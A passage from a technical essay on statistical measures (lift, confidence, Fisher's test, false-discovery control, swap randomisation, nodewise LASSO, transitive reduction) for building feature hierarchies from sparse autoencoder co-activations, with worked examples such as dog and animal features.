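| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 905 | 613 |
| E | 250,000 | 7 |

Pairs with many expected co-firings hardly change, while pair E drops from far above "animal" to far below it. The two features with a single co-firing drop from 400 to 3. However, the adjusted value for pair E depends mostly on the choice of constant. Adding 0.05 instead of 0.5 would give 61, above "animal" again. The adjustment is a sensible way to stop rare pairs from dominating a ranking, but a rare pair's adjusted score shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how strongly the features are associated.

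### Lift depends on irrelevant text

Suppose we double the corpus by adding a million tokens of code on which neither "dog" nor "animal" fires. The two features still fire on the same tokens, so confidence stays at 0.98. But the density of "animal" falls from 2% to 1%, and lift rises from 49 to 98. Lift would also double for any other pair of features that don't fire on the new text.

Data miners call inputs of this kind null transactions, and they call a measure null-invariant if adding them doesn't change its value. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures* (2013) describes null-invariance as one of several properties used to compare measures, and notes that Tan, Kumar and Srivastava examined 21 measures in 2002. Null transactions are especially common with SAEs. In pair A, 98% of tokens activate neither feature, and for two features of average density in the million-feature SAEs, the share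 is at least 99.99%. Lift therefore depends heavily on tokens on which neither feature fires.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Association Analysis* supports null-invariance with the example of the words "data" and "mining", arguing that adding articles about ice fishing to a set of documents shouldn't change the relationship between them. Duan and colleagues argue that if articles about ice fishing come to dominate the collection, the original documents become background noise and the correlation between the two words should weaken.

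Lift doesn't satisfy either side, because it gets stronger as the unrelated articles accumulate. For claims about meaning, null-invariance seems more convincing. A dog is an animal however much code the corpus contains, and it would be strange if adding more code doubled the evidence for that. But Duan and colleagues are right that the background matters for judging whether a high confidence is surprising. In Pair B, if the parent also doesn't fire on the added code, its density falls to 47.5% and the pair's lift rises from 1 to 2. The higher lift reflects a real association, though not one specific to dogs. On the enlarged corpus, the parent feature separates prose from code to some extent, and dog tokens are in prose.

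Measures that aren't null-invariant also differ in how much null transactions affect them. *Rate of Change Analysis for Interestingness Measures* classifies 50 measures by how their values respond to a small change in each cell of the two-by-two table, and one of its criteria is how they behave as inputs are added. When null transactions double the size of the corpus, the conviction of pair A rises only from 49 to 49.5, and its added value only from 0.96 to 0.97. Both approach a limit as the parent's density approaches zero, whereas lift keeps growing in proportion to corpus size. Conviction and added value are therefore nearly null-invariant for rare parents, but not for dense ones such as pair B's, where conviction rises from 1 to 10.5.

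### Why null-invariance does not repair the test

Null-invariance alone does not solve the problem. Confidence is already null-invariant, since it uses only the inputs on which the child fires, and that restriction is why it fails on pair B.

The problem is general. Take any numbers of inputs on which both features fire, only the parent fires and only the child fires. There is always a number of null inputs that would make the features independent, namely

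neither = (parent only × child only) / both

For pair B, this is 949,050 × 50 / 950 = 49,950, which is exactly the number in the sample. With a million more null inputs, the features would be positively associated, and with fewer than 49,950 they would be negatively associated. A null-invariant measure has the same value in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish independence from positive or negative association.

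Two reasonable requirements for a correlation measure conflict. Duan and colleagues require the measure to have one fixed value whenever features are independent. Supporters of null-invariance want it not to depend on the number of null inputs. A measure that met both requirements would have to give the same fixed value to every pair of features that ever co-fire, because the features in any such pair become independent with the right number of null inputs. A researcher who wants to know about both inclusion and independence therefore has to report at least two measures.

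### Measures built from the two confidences

Null-invariant measures help with a different question, how the two firing sets overlap. The main ones can all be calculated from the conditional probabilities a = P(p|c), the confidence from child to parent, and b = P(c|p), the confidence from parent to child.

- All-confidence is the smaller of a and b.
- Cosine is √(ab).
- Jaccard is the number of inputs on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. It equals 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1).
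- The Kulczynski measure is the average, (a + b) / 2.

All-confidence, cosine and Kulczynski each average a and b or choose between them, and they differ in how much a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. From lowest to highest, with ties possible, the order is always Jaccard, all-confidence, cosine, Kulczynski. The cosine here is computed over the whole corpus, unlike Bricken and colleagues' masked cosine. For pair A it is 0.22, whereas the masked version over the child's inputs would be 0.99 if activation strengths were constant.

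Suppose inclusion is perfect, so the parent p fires on every input where the child c does, and p is r times as frequent as c. Then a is 1 and b is 1/r, so Jaccard and all-confidence are both 1/r, cosine is 1/√r, and Kulczynski is (1 + 1/r)/2. If "animal" is 20 times as common as "dog", the highest possible Jaccard score is 0.05, even if both features detect their concepts perfectly. Requiring a Jaccard score of at least 0.5 would rule out every parent more than twice as frequent as its child.

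*Association Analysis* shows how widespread this penalty is by ranking ten two-by-two tables with nine measures. In one table, two items occur together 61 times, the common item occurs alone 2,483 times and the rare item occurs alone 4 times, out of 10,000 transactions. This resembles a parent-child pair, since the common item is present in 94% of the transactions that contain the rare one but only 25% of all transactions. Seven of the nine measures, including Jaccard, cosine, all-confidence and leverage, rank this table last, while lift ranks it first. Last place is reasonable when looking for items that usually occur together, because the common item mostly occurs without the rare one, but it would mean discarding one of the better candidates when looking for a hierarchy.

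The Kulczynski measure penalizes asymmetric pairs less, because high confidence in one direction keeps it from falling far below 0.5. Han and colleagues recommend it for data with many null transactions and illustrate it with pairs of coauthors in computer science. Student-advisor pairs tend to have a high Kulczynski value, a middling cosine and a low Jaccard score, as one would expect if students write most of their papers with their advisors while advisors also publish with many other people.

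Han and colleagues suggest pairing Kulczynski with the imbalance ratio, which measures how much the two features differ in frequency:

imbalance ratio = |n(p) − n(c)| / (number of inputs on which at least one fires)

A value of 0 means that both features fire equally often. Values close to 1 mean that one is far more frequent. These are the results for the five pairs:

| Pair | Confidence, P(p given c) | Reverse confidence, P(c given p) | Jaccard | Cosine | Kulczynski | Imbalance ratio |
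|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog, animal | 0.98 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| B: dog, almost always active feature | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.999 |
| C: dog, dense feature without clear meaning | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| D: near-duplicates | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| E: two very rare features | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

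All-confidence equals the reverse confidence in every row, since that is the smaller of the two.

Every symmetric measure in the table ranks D first, E second and "Animal" third. These measures are highest when two features fire on the same inputs, and D and E come closest to this. "Animal" scores well below both, though one is a near-duplicate and the other has three co-firings. A researcher who built a hierarchy from the pairs with the highest Kulczynski or cosine scores would mostly find duplicates.

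The Kulczynski measure also barely separates A, B and C, at 0.51, 0.48 and 0.50. When the parent is much more frequent than the child, the reverse confidence is close to zero, so the average is close to half of ordinary confidence and fails for common parents in the same way. Perfect inclusion in a much broader parent gives a value of about 0.5 with a high imbalance ratio, but so does an unrelated feature that is active almost everywhere. Hahsler describes a value of 0.5 as neutral and typically uninteresting, which is sensible advice in many applications but would here mean overlooking real inclusions.

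The imbalance ratio does separate D from A, at 0.05 and 0.95. But it doesn't measure how good a link is, and ranking pairs from highest to lowest would put pair B first. It also doesn't show which feature is more frequent, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference.

The Kulczynski measure and the imbalance ratio together contain the same information as the two confidences, except for the direction. Since direction matters in a hierarchy, reporting the two confidences is simpler. "0.98 one way and 0.049 the other" is easier to interpret than "Kulczynski 0.51, imbalance ratio 0.95", and also shows which feature would be the parent.

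### Which measure answers which question

Lift, conviction and added value can all be used to test whether the parent is more common on the child's inputs than elsewhere. A lift close to 1 is a good reason to drop a link, and this removes pair B. Added value is the easiest to use for a whole dictionary because it has a direction, always lies between −1 and 1, and doesn't become very large for rare features. It still slightly favours rare parents, since a parent that fires on 20% of tokens can't score above 0.8, but the certainty factor avoids that ceiling.

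The two confidences are best for telling inclusion from equivalence. If both are high, as in pair D, the features fire on nearly the same inputs and are probably close to duplicates, so one might merge them or draw a link without an arrow. If only the confidence from child to parent is high, the firing sets are consistent with inclusion. There is no natural boundary between these cases. If a parent fires twice as often as its child, the confidence from parent to child is about 0.5. The pair could then be a real hierarchy in which the parent has only two common kinds, or two versions of one feature with different thresholds.

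Lift has a narrower use in choosing between several ancestors of the same child. Once a researcher has removed duplicates and links with too little data, the candidate with the highest lift is the most specific, and probably the best choice for an immediate parent. The number of extra co-firings also helps here, because it shows that pair E's lift of 250,000 is based on three tokens.

Data mining offers less guidance on exact thresholds. In *Objectively evaluating interestingness measures for frequent itemset mining*, Zimmermann pointed out that after more than 15 years of research on finding sets of items that occur together, nobody had tested the methods on data where the true patterns were known, so it was unclear whether they recovered those patterns at all. The formulas above show what raises or lowers each measure, but not how many of the links that pass a given threshold are correct.

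Pair C is the hardest of the five. It has perfect confidence, 800 extra co-firings, a lift well above 1, and the imbalance expected of a broad parent. A "noun" feature that fired on 20% of tokens, including every dog token, would produce the same counts, and "noun" is a reasonable parent for a feature that responds to the word "dog". Every measure here uses only those counts, so each would give the noun–dog pair the same score as Pair C.

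## Links produced by chance and by shared context

In a finite sample of text, a child that fires only a few times may happen to do so where an unrelated parent is active, and the pair will then pass the implication test by luck. Two features may also co-fire because both respond to the same kind of text, such as computer code. Significance tests can remove most of the lucky links but not those that come from shared context, because those associations are real and will reappear in a new sample.

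### Perfect confidence by luck

Suppose a child fires on n tokens and an unrelated candidate parent has density d. If each token is an independent draw, the parent fires on all n of them with probability

dⁿ

If a child fires five times, an unrelated parent with a density of 0.2 has a 0.00032 chance of firing all five times the child does. This chance is negligible for one pair, but 1,000 such children and 100 such parents form 100,000 pairs, so we should expect about 32 links with perfect confidence between unrelated features. If the threshold is 0.8, the parent needs to fire on only four of the five occasions, and the expected number of spurious links rises to 672.

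With ten firings per child instead of five, the expected number of perfect links drops to 0.01. Ruling out chance links takes much more data when the parents fire more often. If the 100 parents each fired on half of all tokens, the expected number with ten firings per child would still be about 98.

Real dictionaries contain far more pairs than the example. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features, which form about 604 million ordered pairs, roughly 6,000 times as many.

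### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two unrelated features with the observed densities would co-fire at least as often as they did. Imagine an urn with N balls, one per token, in which the n(p) balls for tokens that activate the parent are white. A child that fires without regard to the parent is like a random draw of n(c) balls without replacement. The chance of drawing exactly r white balls is

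P(r) = C(n(p), r) × C(N − n(p), n(c) − r) / C(N, n(c))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up P(r) from the observed number of co-firings upwards gives the p-value. When the child is rare and the parent covers all its firings, this is almost exactly dⁿ.

Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, subtract this p-value from 1 and call the result hyper-confidence. To show why it is needed, they consider two independent items that each appear in 1% of 10,000 transactions. The items are expected to co-occur once, but there is a 26% chance that they co-occur at least twice, which gives a lift of 2 or more.

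Among the five example pairs, only pair B (dog and the almost always active feature) fails the test. It has 950 co-firings, the number expected by chance, so its p-value is about 0.5. The two very rare features in pair E pass easily, with a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, because the parent fires on only 4 tokens in a million and an unrelated child would almost never fire on three of them.

But the test only rules out independence, and a parent-child link requires the parent to fire whenever the child does. If the child fires three times and the parent fires each time, the true confidence could still be as low as 0.37, since at that value we would see this result 5% of the time. To be 95% sure that the true confidence exceeds 0.9, we would need at least 29 firings of the child, with the parent firing each time.

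With frequent features, the test detects associations too weak to matter. In the earlier example, a frequent child raises its parent's probability only from 0.90 to 0.92, yet the 2,000 extra co-firings put the count 22 standard deviations above the expected number. The link in pair C has a p-value of about 0.2¹⁰⁰⁰, even though its dense feature has no clear meaning. A large p-value is a good reason to discard a link, but a tiny one is little indication of how good the link is.

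### Correcting for millions of tests

A researcher who runs many tests will often get p-values below 0.05 by chance. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) notes that up to 500 of 10,000 spurious patterns will pass at this level. Fisher's test gives the same p-value for "A implies B" as for "B implies A", so testing every pair in the dictionary of 24,576 features takes 302 million tests rather than 604 million. Even if all the features were independent, up to 15 million pairs would pass.

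The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the cutoff becomes 0.05 / 302 million, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which keeps the chance of accepting any spurious pair to at most 5%. The table shows how often a child feature must fire for the pair to pass, assuming the parent fires every time the child does.

| Parent's density | Firings the child needs |
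|---|---|
| 0.005% | 3 |
| 2% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 95% | 440 |

A minimum support (a fixed threshold on the number of co-firings) is a poor substitute for a significance test. With these numbers, a minimum of 14 would discard well-supported links to rare parents and accept chance links to dense ones. *Assessing the statistical significance of association rules* (Hämäläinen, 2014) makes the general point that a stronger dependence can be significant at a lower frequency, so no single minimum frequency works for every rule.

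Webb's *Filtered-top-k Association Discovery* gives an extreme example from a forestry dataset with 581,012 records. One statistically sound rule has a lift of 361 but holds on only six records. The rule with the most support holds on 580,904 records and has a confidence of 0.9998, yet the association is negative because all 105 records without the consequent meet the rule's condition. The next 197 million rules by support are also negative. A minimum support is still useful for saving computation and ensuring there is enough data to estimate confidence.

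The Bonferroni correction can discard many real associations along with the spurious ones. Hahsler and Hornik tested pairs of product categories in a grocer's records and in simulated records without any associations. At a hyper-confidence of 0.99, 108 rules passed in the simulated data and 3,732 in the real data. They estimated that about 5% of the rules from the real data, or roughly 190, were spurious. The Bonferroni correction removed every rule from the simulated data but left only 652 in the real data, so it probably discarded thousands of real associations to remove about 190 spurious ones.

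False-discovery control allows some errors in order to find more real links. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most qk/m, and accepts the first k links. On average, no more than a share q of the accepted links will be spurious. If a researcher tests 302 million pairs with q = 0.1 and accepts a million, the cutoff is about 0.00033, which is two million times looser than Bonferroni's, but up to 100,000 of the accepted links may be spurious. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, which may not hold for tests that share features.

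Webb also describes holdout evaluation, which searches for rules in one part of the data and tests them in another. The correction then only has to cover the rules found in the search. If the search finds 10,000 candidate links, the Bonferroni cutoff is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a child whose parent has a density of 20% needs 8 covered firings in the held-out data instead of 14. For text, each document should be entirely on one side of the split.

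### Tokens from one document are not independent draws

All these calculations treat tokens as interchangeable. Hämäläinen states this assumption explicitly for a related test, which treats every row of the data as an independent trial. Text violates the assumption because a document about dogs stays on that topic for many tokens, and a language model carries information from earlier tokens into later ones.

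Suppose a parent fires on every token in a fifth of all documents and nowhere else, while an unrelated child fires 14 times in a single document. Fisher's test gives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the parent fires on all 14 of those tokens, so the pair passes even the Bonferroni cutoff. The true probability is 0.2, because the 14 firings share a document and count as only one independent draw.

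Most features will be less extreme. Survey statisticians use a formula for such clustered samples:

effective number of firings = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of times the child fires in each document that activates it, and ρ is the correlation between the parent's activity on any two of the tokens where the child fires in the same document. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.5, then 1,000 firings carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, which is still plenty for pair A. In pair E, though, all three co-firings could come from one page that repeats an odd phrase three times, in which case the p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ is meaningless.

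*Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on longer chunks of text, measures this persistence as the rate at which a feature is active in both of two neighbouring chunks, minus the rate for chunks of matched length from different documents. One could adapt this to pairs of features by lining up the parent's firings in one document with the child's firings in another of similar length. This would preserve each feature's runs of activity while breaking any connection between the two features. An easier precaution is to require that the features co-fire in several documents.

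### A code feature and its apparent child

Sampling tokens independently wouldn't remove links produced by shared context. Suppose 10% of a million tokens are code and the rest are prose. Within code, p fires on 95% of tokens and c on 1%, independently of each other. In prose, p fires on 0.1% of tokens and c never fires.

| | Tokens | p fires | c fires | Both fire | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
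| Code | 100,000 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Prose | 900,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| All text | 1,000,000 | 95,900 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 9.9 |

Within code, p is active almost everywhere and c's firing gives no information about it, as in pair B. On the whole corpus, however, p looks like a good parent of c. The two fire together 950 times where chance predicts 96, so the p-value is practically zero. Lift is 9.9, added value is 0.85 and the certainty factor is 0.94. The pooled lift measures only how unevenly the corpus divides into code and prose, and it would fall to 2 if half of the text were code.

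Whether the link is wrong depends on what p and c respond to. If p responds to code and c responds to loop statements, someone browsing the dictionary would probably want the link. If p instead responds to an indentation style that most programmers use, c is not a kind of p, even though the co-activation counts could be the same.

A lift of 1 within a context doesn't prove that a link is meaningless. If we kept only the tokens that refer to animals, a good "animal" feature would fire on nearly all of them, so its lift with "dog" would be close to 1. Splitting the corpus by context shows whether the context accounts for an association, but it removes a correct link when the context is the parent concept.

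*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) filters features by domain because an unorganised dictionary mixes domain concepts with generic and weakly grounded features. This should keep many broad, unrelated parents out of the graph. But a domain such as biology contains narrower contexts, including reference lists and laboratory protocols, and each can still produce links between unrelated features.

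### Null models and swap randomisation

Researchers can randomise the data and rerun the whole analysis instead of calculating a p-value from a formula. The result depends on which properties of the data the randomisation preserves.

The simplest null model shuffles each feature's activations across tokens separately, which preserves only the feature's density. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such a null to judge whether features from a new type of SAE differ from those of a standard one. The raw score counts a feature as novel if its firing set has a Jaccard overlap below 0.1 with that of every standard feature. Random firing sets of the same size often meet this condition too, so the rarity of features partly inflates the score.

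A shuffle of this kind ignores the fact that some tokens activate many more features than others. Suppose half of all firings fall on the busiest 10% of tokens, and features are otherwise independent. Each feature is then 5 times as common as its average on busy tokens and 0.56 times as common elsewhere. The lift of every pair is

0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56² ≈ 2.8

although no two features have any particular connection.

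*Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, 2006) corrects for this by preserving the table's row totals as well as its column totals. With tokens as rows and features as columns, each step picks two tokens, u and v, and two features, A and B, such that A fires on u but not v, and B fires on v but not u. It then makes A fire on v and B on u instead. Both features keep their density, and both tokens keep their number of active features. After roughly as many swaps as the table has firings, it is approximately a random table with the original totals.

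Gionis and colleagues show the difference this makes with two small datasets. The columns for items X and Y are the same in both, so any measure based on the two-by-two table gives the same answer. In one dataset X and Y occur together in ordinary rows, and in the other only in rows that contain nearly every item. Gionis and colleagues copied each dataset ten times, which gave 60 co-occurrences of X and Y in both. In 1,000 randomised versions of the first, the average number of co-occurrences was 52.4 and the highest was 59, so the association was significant (p = 0.001). For the second the average was 63.2, so X and Y occurred together slightly less often than the totals alone would predict.

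The effect can also be large in real data. A Belgian supermarket's records contained 1,384 frequent combinations of two or more items. Swap randomisation, which preserves row and column totals, produced 1,616, and 88% of the original combinations were still frequent, so the totals could explain most of them. Shuffling each column separately left only 860 on average, which on its own would suggest that many of the combinations reflect real associations. In a dataset of university courses, only 4% of the frequent combinations were still frequent after the swaps, so most of them reflected something beyond the totals.

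How much swapping matters for an SAE depends on its activation function. A TopK SAE activates K features on every token, so no token has more active features than another. This fixed total makes features slightly less likely to fire together. If all features were equally common, each pair would co-fire about 1/K less often than independence predicts, or 2% less for K = 50. But a null model that picks K features at random for each token would be wrong, because it gives every feature the same density. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the features of a TopK SAE split into a rarely used majority and a heavily used minority.

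The number of active features varies between tokens in BatchTopK, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so a null model for these SAEs should preserve each token's count.

Swap randomisation doesn't detect shared context. If the code and prose example came from a TopK SAE, every token would have the same number of active features, and the randomised tables would contain about 96 co-firings of p and c rather than 950. The link would look highly significant. Allowing swaps only between two code tokens or two prose tokens would raise the expected number to about 950, and the link would no longer look significant. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues, 2020) develops randomisation for this purpose, to test whether a new result merely reflects structure that another method, such as clustering, has already found. But the researcher has to know about the context and include it in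 the null model.

The number of random tables also limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 tables the minimum is 1/1,001, and reaching the Bonferroni cutoff for 302 million pairs would take about six billion. A more practical approach is to count the links that pass in the randomised data and divide by the number that pass in the real data. This estimates the share of links that the null model can explain.

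### Conditional dependence between features

Rather than choosing contexts by hand, one could let the other features in the dictionary represent them. Two features are conditionally independent given a third, q, if

P(p and c | q) = P(p | q) × P(c | q)

and the same holds where q is silent. In the example, p and c are strongly associated overall but independent given a feature that fires exactly on code.

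*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a study presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies this idea to whole dictionaries. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* first screens candidate pairs by support. It then uses nodewise LASSO, a form of regression that predicts each feature's activation from those of its candidate neighbours by minimising

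Σ (c − Σ βⱼfⱼ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The outer sum in the first term runs over tokens, fⱼ is the activation of candidate j, and βⱼ is its weight. The penalty λ sets most weights to exactly zero. A feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it helps predict c when the other candidates are in the model. Finally, the study compares the resulting links with those from a resampled null.

The researchers applied the method to GemmaScope SAEs on general web text (FineWeb) and on a biology corpus (WMDP-bio). The graphs were sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor raw correlations between activations explained the graphs well. Some structure appeared in both corpora and some in only one, so a link can still depend on the choice of text.

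*preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar procedure in more detail. It uses an SAE with about 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 27B. For each feature, the procedure keeps the candidates with the strongest correlations, runs the LASSO, and accepts a link only if each feature helps predict the other. The author repeated this on 30 random samples and on a null version of each, made by shuffling every feature's activations separately.

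| Samples in which a link appears | Links in real data | Links expected from the null |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Chance could explain an estimated 96% of the links that appeared at least once. Requiring a link to repeat once cut that share to 3.5%. This is strong evidence that a hierarchy built from a single small sample needs replication, even after regression has removed most candidate links.

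The 3.5% applies only to a null that preserves density. The shuffle breaks up busy tokens, documents and domains, so any link that arises from them counts as a discovery unless the regression removes it. The 302 most stable links included groups for possessive pronouns and forms of "to be", but also many tiny groups that mostly contained near-duplicates. The author cautions that stability under resampling from one dataset doesn't show that the features are faithful to the model.

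Knockoffs offer a stricter comparison than shuffling. They are synthetic copies that imitate the correlations among the original features but have no connection to the outcome beyond what the originals explain. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its copy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to 512 highly active features from a small language model, with the sentiment of film reviews as the outcome, and selected 129 at a target false-discovery rate of 10%.

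Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature can fail to predict sentiment because it responds to something else, or because its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. The copies also came from a Gaussian distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly exact zeros, so the error guarantee is at best approximate. The experiment didn't test links between features, but one could do so by using a child's firing as the outcome and possible parents as predictors, with a separate analysis for every child.

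### What conditioning can and cannot remove

Conditioning works perfectly in the example if the dictionary contains a feature q that fires on every code token and nowhere else. Then c fires on 1% of the tokens where q fires, whether or not p also fires, so the regression gives p zero weight.

It works much less well if q is imperfect. Suppose q fires on a random half of code tokens. Among tokens where q doesn't fire, c fires on 0.98% of those that activate p and only 0.003% of the rest, because p still helps identify code tokens. The link also remains if the screening step discards q or if no feature represents the context. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) notes the same limitation in graphical LASSO, a related method, which doesn't account for unobserved common causes that make variables correlate.

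The mathematical guarantees are also weaker for SAEs. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that nodewise regression can recover a sparse conditional independence graph, given enough data from a multivariate normal distribution. SAE activations are far from normally distributed, so the LessWrong post describes its graph as an approximation.

Conditioning on a third feature can create an association between two independent features. Suppose p and c are independent, each fires on 10% of tokens, and q fires whenever at least one of them does. Among the tokens where q fires, p is active on 53%, but on only 10% of those where c is also active. A regression that includes q will therefore show a negative relation between p and c. Researchers looking for parent features should check the sign of a link as well as its presence.

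The biggest limitation of these graphs for building a hierarchy is that they have no direction. They also tend to miss broad parents if the screening uses correlation. If "dog" fires only where "animal" does, but "animal" is 20 times as common, their correlation is only about 0.22. Near-duplicates of "dog" and other features of similar frequency can then easily displace "animal" from the strongest candidates.

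## Redundant links and the assumption of transitivity

Because these regression graphs have no direction, researchers who want a hierarchy usually keep the confidence links and prune them afterwards. Suppose "poodle", "dog", "mammal", "animal" and "organism" form a chain in which each feature fires only where the next one does. The implication test links every pair, which gives 10 links where 4 would be enough. A chain of n features produces n(n − 1)/2 links. Dense features, such as the parent in pair B, add many more.

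Some of these links are redundant because other links already imply them, and others because the parent's density alone predicts the confidence. The usual clean-up uses only the shape of the graph and assumes that links are transitive, so that if c implies p and p implies a more general feature g, then c implies g. This holds for exact inclusion, but not for links that only require a confidence above 0.9.

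### The usual clean-up

Grandien and colleagues describe a typical procedure, which they apply to image SAEs with about 6,144 features. They start from Wittenmayer and colleagues' weighted score, computed on 500,000 images for most of their SAEs, and then proceed as follows:

1. Discard features that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images.
2. Link parent to child wherever the score reaches 0.9.
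3. Find the roots, which are features without a parent. Keep each root that has at least five features below it, along with those features, and delete everything else.
4. Delete every feature whose children number at least 5% of the dictionary, or 308 features.
5. Apply transitive reduction, which deletes the link from u to v if a longer path also leads from u to v.

The first step would remove pair E, whose child fires three times. The fourth step would remove the parent in pair B, because a feature that fires on 95% of inputs will have far more than 308 children. But counting children is a crude substitute for comparing with density. The dense feature in pair C would stay if it had only 200 children, even if they were all meaningless.

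The fourth step can also delete a genuine general concept. Before transitive reduction, the children of "animal" include every more specific feature that links directly to it, not only those one level below. An "animal" feature with 10 immediate children and 400 descendants could therefore be deleted, although it would survive if the reduction came first. The order of the third and fourth steps also matters for small groups. Three noisy features under an almost always active root pass the third step because the root has thousands of descendants. The fourth step then deletes the root and can leave those three features behind.

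Grandien and colleagues found that transitive reduction made graphs easier to read and left their quality scores essentially unchanged. However, those scores cover only single features, single links, or a parent and its immediate children, so they don't measure whether the relation also holds between the first and last features on a two-link path.

### Two strong links can hide a missing one

Suppose "penguin" (c) fires on 100 tokens, all of them among the 1,000 on which "bird" (p) fires. A feature for flying things (g) fires on the other 900 bird tokens but on none of the penguin tokens. The confidences are:

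- from "penguin" to "bird", 100/100 = 1
- from "bird" to "flying", 900/1,000 = 0.9
- from "penguin" to "flying", 0/100 = 0

The first two links pass at a threshold of 0.9, so the graph contains a path from "flying" through "bird" to "penguin", although "flying" and "penguin" never fire together. This happens because the threshold allows exceptions, and here all of them occur when the child feature "penguin" fires.

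The path from "penguin" to "flying" exists before transitive reduction, but the reduction removes the evidence against it. Suppose "sparrow" fires on another 100 of the bird tokens. Before the reduction, "sparrow" has a direct link to "flying" and "penguin" doesn't. The reduction deletes the sparrow's link because the path through "bird" makes it redundant. Both features are then two steps below "flying", and nothing in the graph distinguishes them. Someone who steered "flying" together with everything under it would also change "penguin".

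If the links represented exact inclusion, we could recover the deleted ones by following the remaining paths. But they represent thresholded confidence, so following the paths also produces links that were not in the original graph.

We can calculate how much two links guarantee about a third. Write |c| for the number of tokens on which c fires, and conf(c→p) for the confidence from c to p. The features c and p fire together on

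conf(c→p) × |c|

tokens. Some of these may lack g, but no more than the total number of p's tokens that lack g, which is

(1 − conf(p→g)) × |p|

Subtracting the second number from the first gives the smallest possible number of tokens on which c and g fire together. Dividing by |c| gives the bound:

conf(c→g) ≥ conf(c→p) − (1 − conf(p→g)) × |p|/|c|

For the penguins, this is 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, so the example is as bad as the bound allows. The guarantee weakens quickly as the intermediate feature becomes more frequent than the child. If both links have a confidence of exactly 0.9, the results are:

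| Frequency of p relative to c | Lowest possible confidence from c to g |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8 |
| 2 times | 0.7 |
| 5 times | 0.4 |
| 9 times or more | 0 |

In pair A, "animal" is 20 times as frequent as "dog", and the confidence is 0.98. To guarantee that "dog" implies some parent of "animal" with a confidence of 0.9, the link from "animal" to that parent would need a confidence of at least 0.996. Longer paths weaken the guarantee further, because every link adds its own exceptions. Links near the top weaken it most, since a small share of a frequent feature's tokens can outnumber all the tokens of a rare descendant.

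The weighted score that Grandien and colleagues use gives an even weaker guarantee, because the missing tokens could be the ones where the child fires most strongly. The term we subtract is therefore multiplied by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to its average.

This is a worst case. If the 100 exceptions were spread evenly over the bird tokens, the confidence from "penguin" to "flying" would be about 0.9. But absorption concentrates exceptions in SAEs. Suppose "animal" fires on every dog token except those about poodles, where the "poodle" feature fires instead. The counts could be identical to those for "flying", "bird" and "penguin". Here, though, the path gives the right answer, since poodles are animals, and the direct count is misleading. When a path and a direct count disagree, the counts alone don't show which is right.

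Even if every link had perfect confidence, a path could still be meaningless because its links can stand for different relations. One hierarchy in Grandien and colleagues places eggs under chickens and chickens under birds. Both links fit their broad definition of a child, but an egg is not a kind of bird.

Thresholds cause a related problem when a child feature has several parents. *Formal and Computational Properties of the Confidence Boost of Association Rules* (Balcázar, 2011) gives an example with 12 transactions, 11 of which contain item B. Of those 11, 10 contain item A, 9 contain item C, and only 8 contain both. At a confidence threshold of 9/11, B implies A and B implies C, but B doesn't imply A and C together. Similarly, a feature that implies each of ten parents with a confidence of 0.9 might never fire on a token where all ten are active.

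### Near-duplicates and loops

Transitive reduction has a unique result only if the graph contains no loops, and near-duplicates like those in pair D create loops. Suppose a dictionary has two nearly identical dog features, each of which passes the test as the other's parent, and both are parents of "poodle". The first dog feature's direct link to "poodle" is then redundant because there is also a path through the second, and the second's direct link is redundant because there is also a path through the first.

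If the program checks every link against the original graph, it deletes both links between "poodle" and the duplicate dog features, and "poodle" loses its connection to dogs. If the program deletes links one at a time, one link survives, but which one depends on the order. The same thing happens if "animal" is a parent of both dog features, because each of its links to them makes the other look redundant.

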